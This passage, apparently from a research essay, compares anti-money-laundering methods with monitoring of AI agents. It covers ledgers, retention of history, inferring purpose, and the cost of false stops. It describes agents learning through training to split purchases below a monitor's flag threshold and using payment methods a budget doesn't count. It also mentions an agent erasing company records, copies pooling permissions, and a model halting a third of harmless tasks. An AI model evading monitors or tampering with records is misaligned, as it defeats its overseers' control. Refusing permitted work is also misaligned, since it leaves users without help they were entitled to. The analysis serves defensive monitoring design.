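Zhu and Wang propose a central ledger that divides the remaining budget between the successors. If the company restores an agent from an old copy, the ledger still counts the money the agent has already spent. The ledger also handles a split that no budget would catch, in which one copy may read sensitive data and another may send messages outside. It requires permission for the complete action, so the copies can't combine their separate permissions to send the data out. This works only if every protected action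 passes through the ledger. The researchers tested their design mainly on 32 prepared decisions, which shows that software can follow the rules but not that a company could route every protected action through the ledger.

Identifiers are less useful than they seem. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) points out that if someone copies an agent's files to two servers, both copies have the same identifier. An investigator can then add up their spending but may not know which copy acted. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes agents that serve several people without recording whom each task was for. A total for such an agent combines work done for unrelated people, like a cash report that lists hundreds of names.

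Adding up agents' actions for each responsible person or company is probably the best default, because copying or restarting an agent then doesn't change the total. A company can do this more easily than a bank because it can issue its agents' credentials itself, whereas money mules don't use the launderer's name. But this doesn't help an AI provider when one user opens several accounts under false names, which is close to smurfing.

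Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of corporation, run by AIs but owned by identifiable humans. Its digital certificate would mark every action taken on its behalf. Launderers already hide behind ordinary companies, so this system would need reliable checks on who really owns each corporation.

Delegation and long-running agents raise further problems. AP2 doesn't yet cover one shopping agent passing its mandate to another. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends time-limited credentials and clear policies on what happens to those credentials when an agent keeps running after the session in which a user authorised it.

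### How much history to keep

A budget needs little history because the software can store a running total and the date it resets. Dakota, a payments company, resets agents' limits on calendar dates, so an agent with a monthly limit of $10,000 could spend $10,000 on 31 July and another $10,000 on 1 August. Dakota rejects a rolling 30-day window because it would wrongly refuse some regular monthly payments, such as one on 15 March after one on 15 February. Customers can't accidentally reset the total by changing the limit, so an agent that has spent $9,000 of a $10,000 limit has $11,000 left if the customer raises the limit to $20,000.

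To detect harmful combinations, a monitor needs more detailed records that cover a longer period, because nobody knows in advance which actions will matter. If the contractor gained access two months before the export began, a monitor with 30 days of history would miss the connection. The agent in the example also shortened the company's records, so the monitor needs its own copy that the agent can't change. The AP2 specification doesn't cover how long to keep evidence of a payment.

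Those longer records can reveal much more about people than a total does. AP2 protects privacy by having the agent disclose only the limits needed to check a particular purchase. That is enough to check a budget. But a monitor can't judge Mei's spa booking without knowing that she is pregnant, so a company that removed medical details from the history would also remove the evidence of harm.

### Purpose without a stable mind

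Courts infer from a pattern of lawful deposits that a customer meant to avoid a report. A monitor can also look for a pattern in an AI agent's actions, but the pattern may have no stable purpose behind it. Arbel and colleagues argue that an AI's goals are not reliably tied to one model or running copy, and that a group of copies may have shared or competing goals. A company may also replace the model behind an agent while keeping the agent's name, and years of harmless work under the old model would then be weak evidence of how the new one will behave. *SoulAuth* (2026), a proposed identity system, can record that the agent's identity continued without establishing that its behaviour did.

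But purpose matters less to a monitor than to a court. A court needs to know the purpose to tell a criminal from a café owner, while a company that pauses an agent isn't punishing anyone and can act on the likely effect of the agent's actions. In Zhou and colleagues' tasks, the user had a legitimate goal and no page was deceptive, so a search for malice would have found nothing.

An agent's written reasoning can provide unusually direct evidence of what it took into account. One DeepSeek model first wrote down the danger in 81 to 87 percent of the runs in which it completed a harmful task. Such a statement resembles a shopkeeper's admission that he knew about cash reports. It doesn't show that the agent intended harm, and Zhou and colleagues caution that written reasoning may not reflect what drives an action.

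### Learning to pass the reviewer

People learn about a reporting threshold from the law or a bank teller. An agent could learn to stay below one through training, without anyone telling it the threshold exists. Suppose a developer gives an agent one point for each purchasing task it completes without a flag. The monitor flags a single $5,400 order 80 percent of the time, but flags a series of twelve small orders only 10 percent of the time. The single order earns 0.2 points on average and the series earns 0.9, so training makes splitting more common even if the agent doesn't intend to avoid review.

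The developer could detect this by looking for purchases bunched just below $500, then running the same tasks with a limit of $700. If the purchases moved up with the limit, the limit was affecting the agent's behaviour. Economists rarely get such a clean experiment, because they have to wait for a government to change the law. The developer could also keep one monitor out of training and use it only for testing. A budget is harder for an agent to learn to evade, since splitting a purchase doesn't change the total, but the agent might still learn to use a payment method that the budget doesn't count.

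### The cost of stopping harmless work

When a bank wrongly flags a customer, an analyst loses some time and the customer may never find out, but pausing an agent by mistake interrupts its work immediately. Zhou and colleagues found that an agent's own caution can also interrupt harmless work. Agents built on models such as DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi carried out between 17.5 and 91.6 percent of the harmful tasks. Claude Opus 5, with its reasoning turned off, carried out only 0.7 percent, but stopped without finishing 32.5 percent of the harmless tasks.

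If harmful tasks were rare, most stops would be wrong, as with banks' alerts. A reviewer that stopped 95 percent of harmful tasks and 12 percent of harmless ones would perform about as well as the models did when they saw all the relevant pages. If one task in 1,000 were harmful, fewer than one in a hundred of that reviewer's stops would be correct. The real share of correct stops would probably be higher, because the researchers made their harmless tasks almost identical to the harmful ones. Still, a user who has to approve dozens of harmless actions may stop reading the requests, and Meta warns about users who confirm blindly.

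### The case against reading whole histories

The best argument against aggregate review of agents is that it is slow, intrusive and unreliable. A bank can take weeks to report a suspicious customer, but an agent can do lasting damage within minutes. Rereading the history before every action would delay all the agent's work. A company can limit the delay by doing a full review only before steps that are hard to reverse, such as a payment or a data export. Wednesday's change to the access records would also need a full review, because changing the setting back wouldn't recover deleted records.

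The objection about reliability is harder to answer. Zhou and colleagues paused an agent on the page where its next click would confirm a booking and asked it whether to go ahead. This reduced harmful bookings by only 5.3 percentage points without reasoning and 11.5 points with reasoning. The agent answered "stop" in 29 to 45 percent of harmful tasks when the decisive fact about the person was on that page, but in only 2 to 14 percent when it had read the fact in an earlier email.

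Models did much better when the researchers gave them the relevant pages together, so a monitor should gather the evidence before judging it. In real work, though, nobody has picked out those pages in advance. Summaries can also introduce errors. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) includes a check for cases where its automatic evaluator described actions the agent had never taken. A monitor should therefore link each claim to the original record so a person can verify it before taking serious action.

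To reduce the intrusion, a company could let software read the full history and show staff only the parts that triggered an alert. Staff would then not see most users' records, but most alerts are likely to be wrong, so most of the users whose records they do see will be innocent.

A company can also rely less on review if it divides permissions among agents in advance. If the agent that manages the database can't change how long the company keeps access records, it can't make all three changes alone. Accountants use the same principle when they require one employee to enter a payment and another to approve it. Dividing permissions protects the company less when the agents can work together, as those that attacked Hugging Face did.
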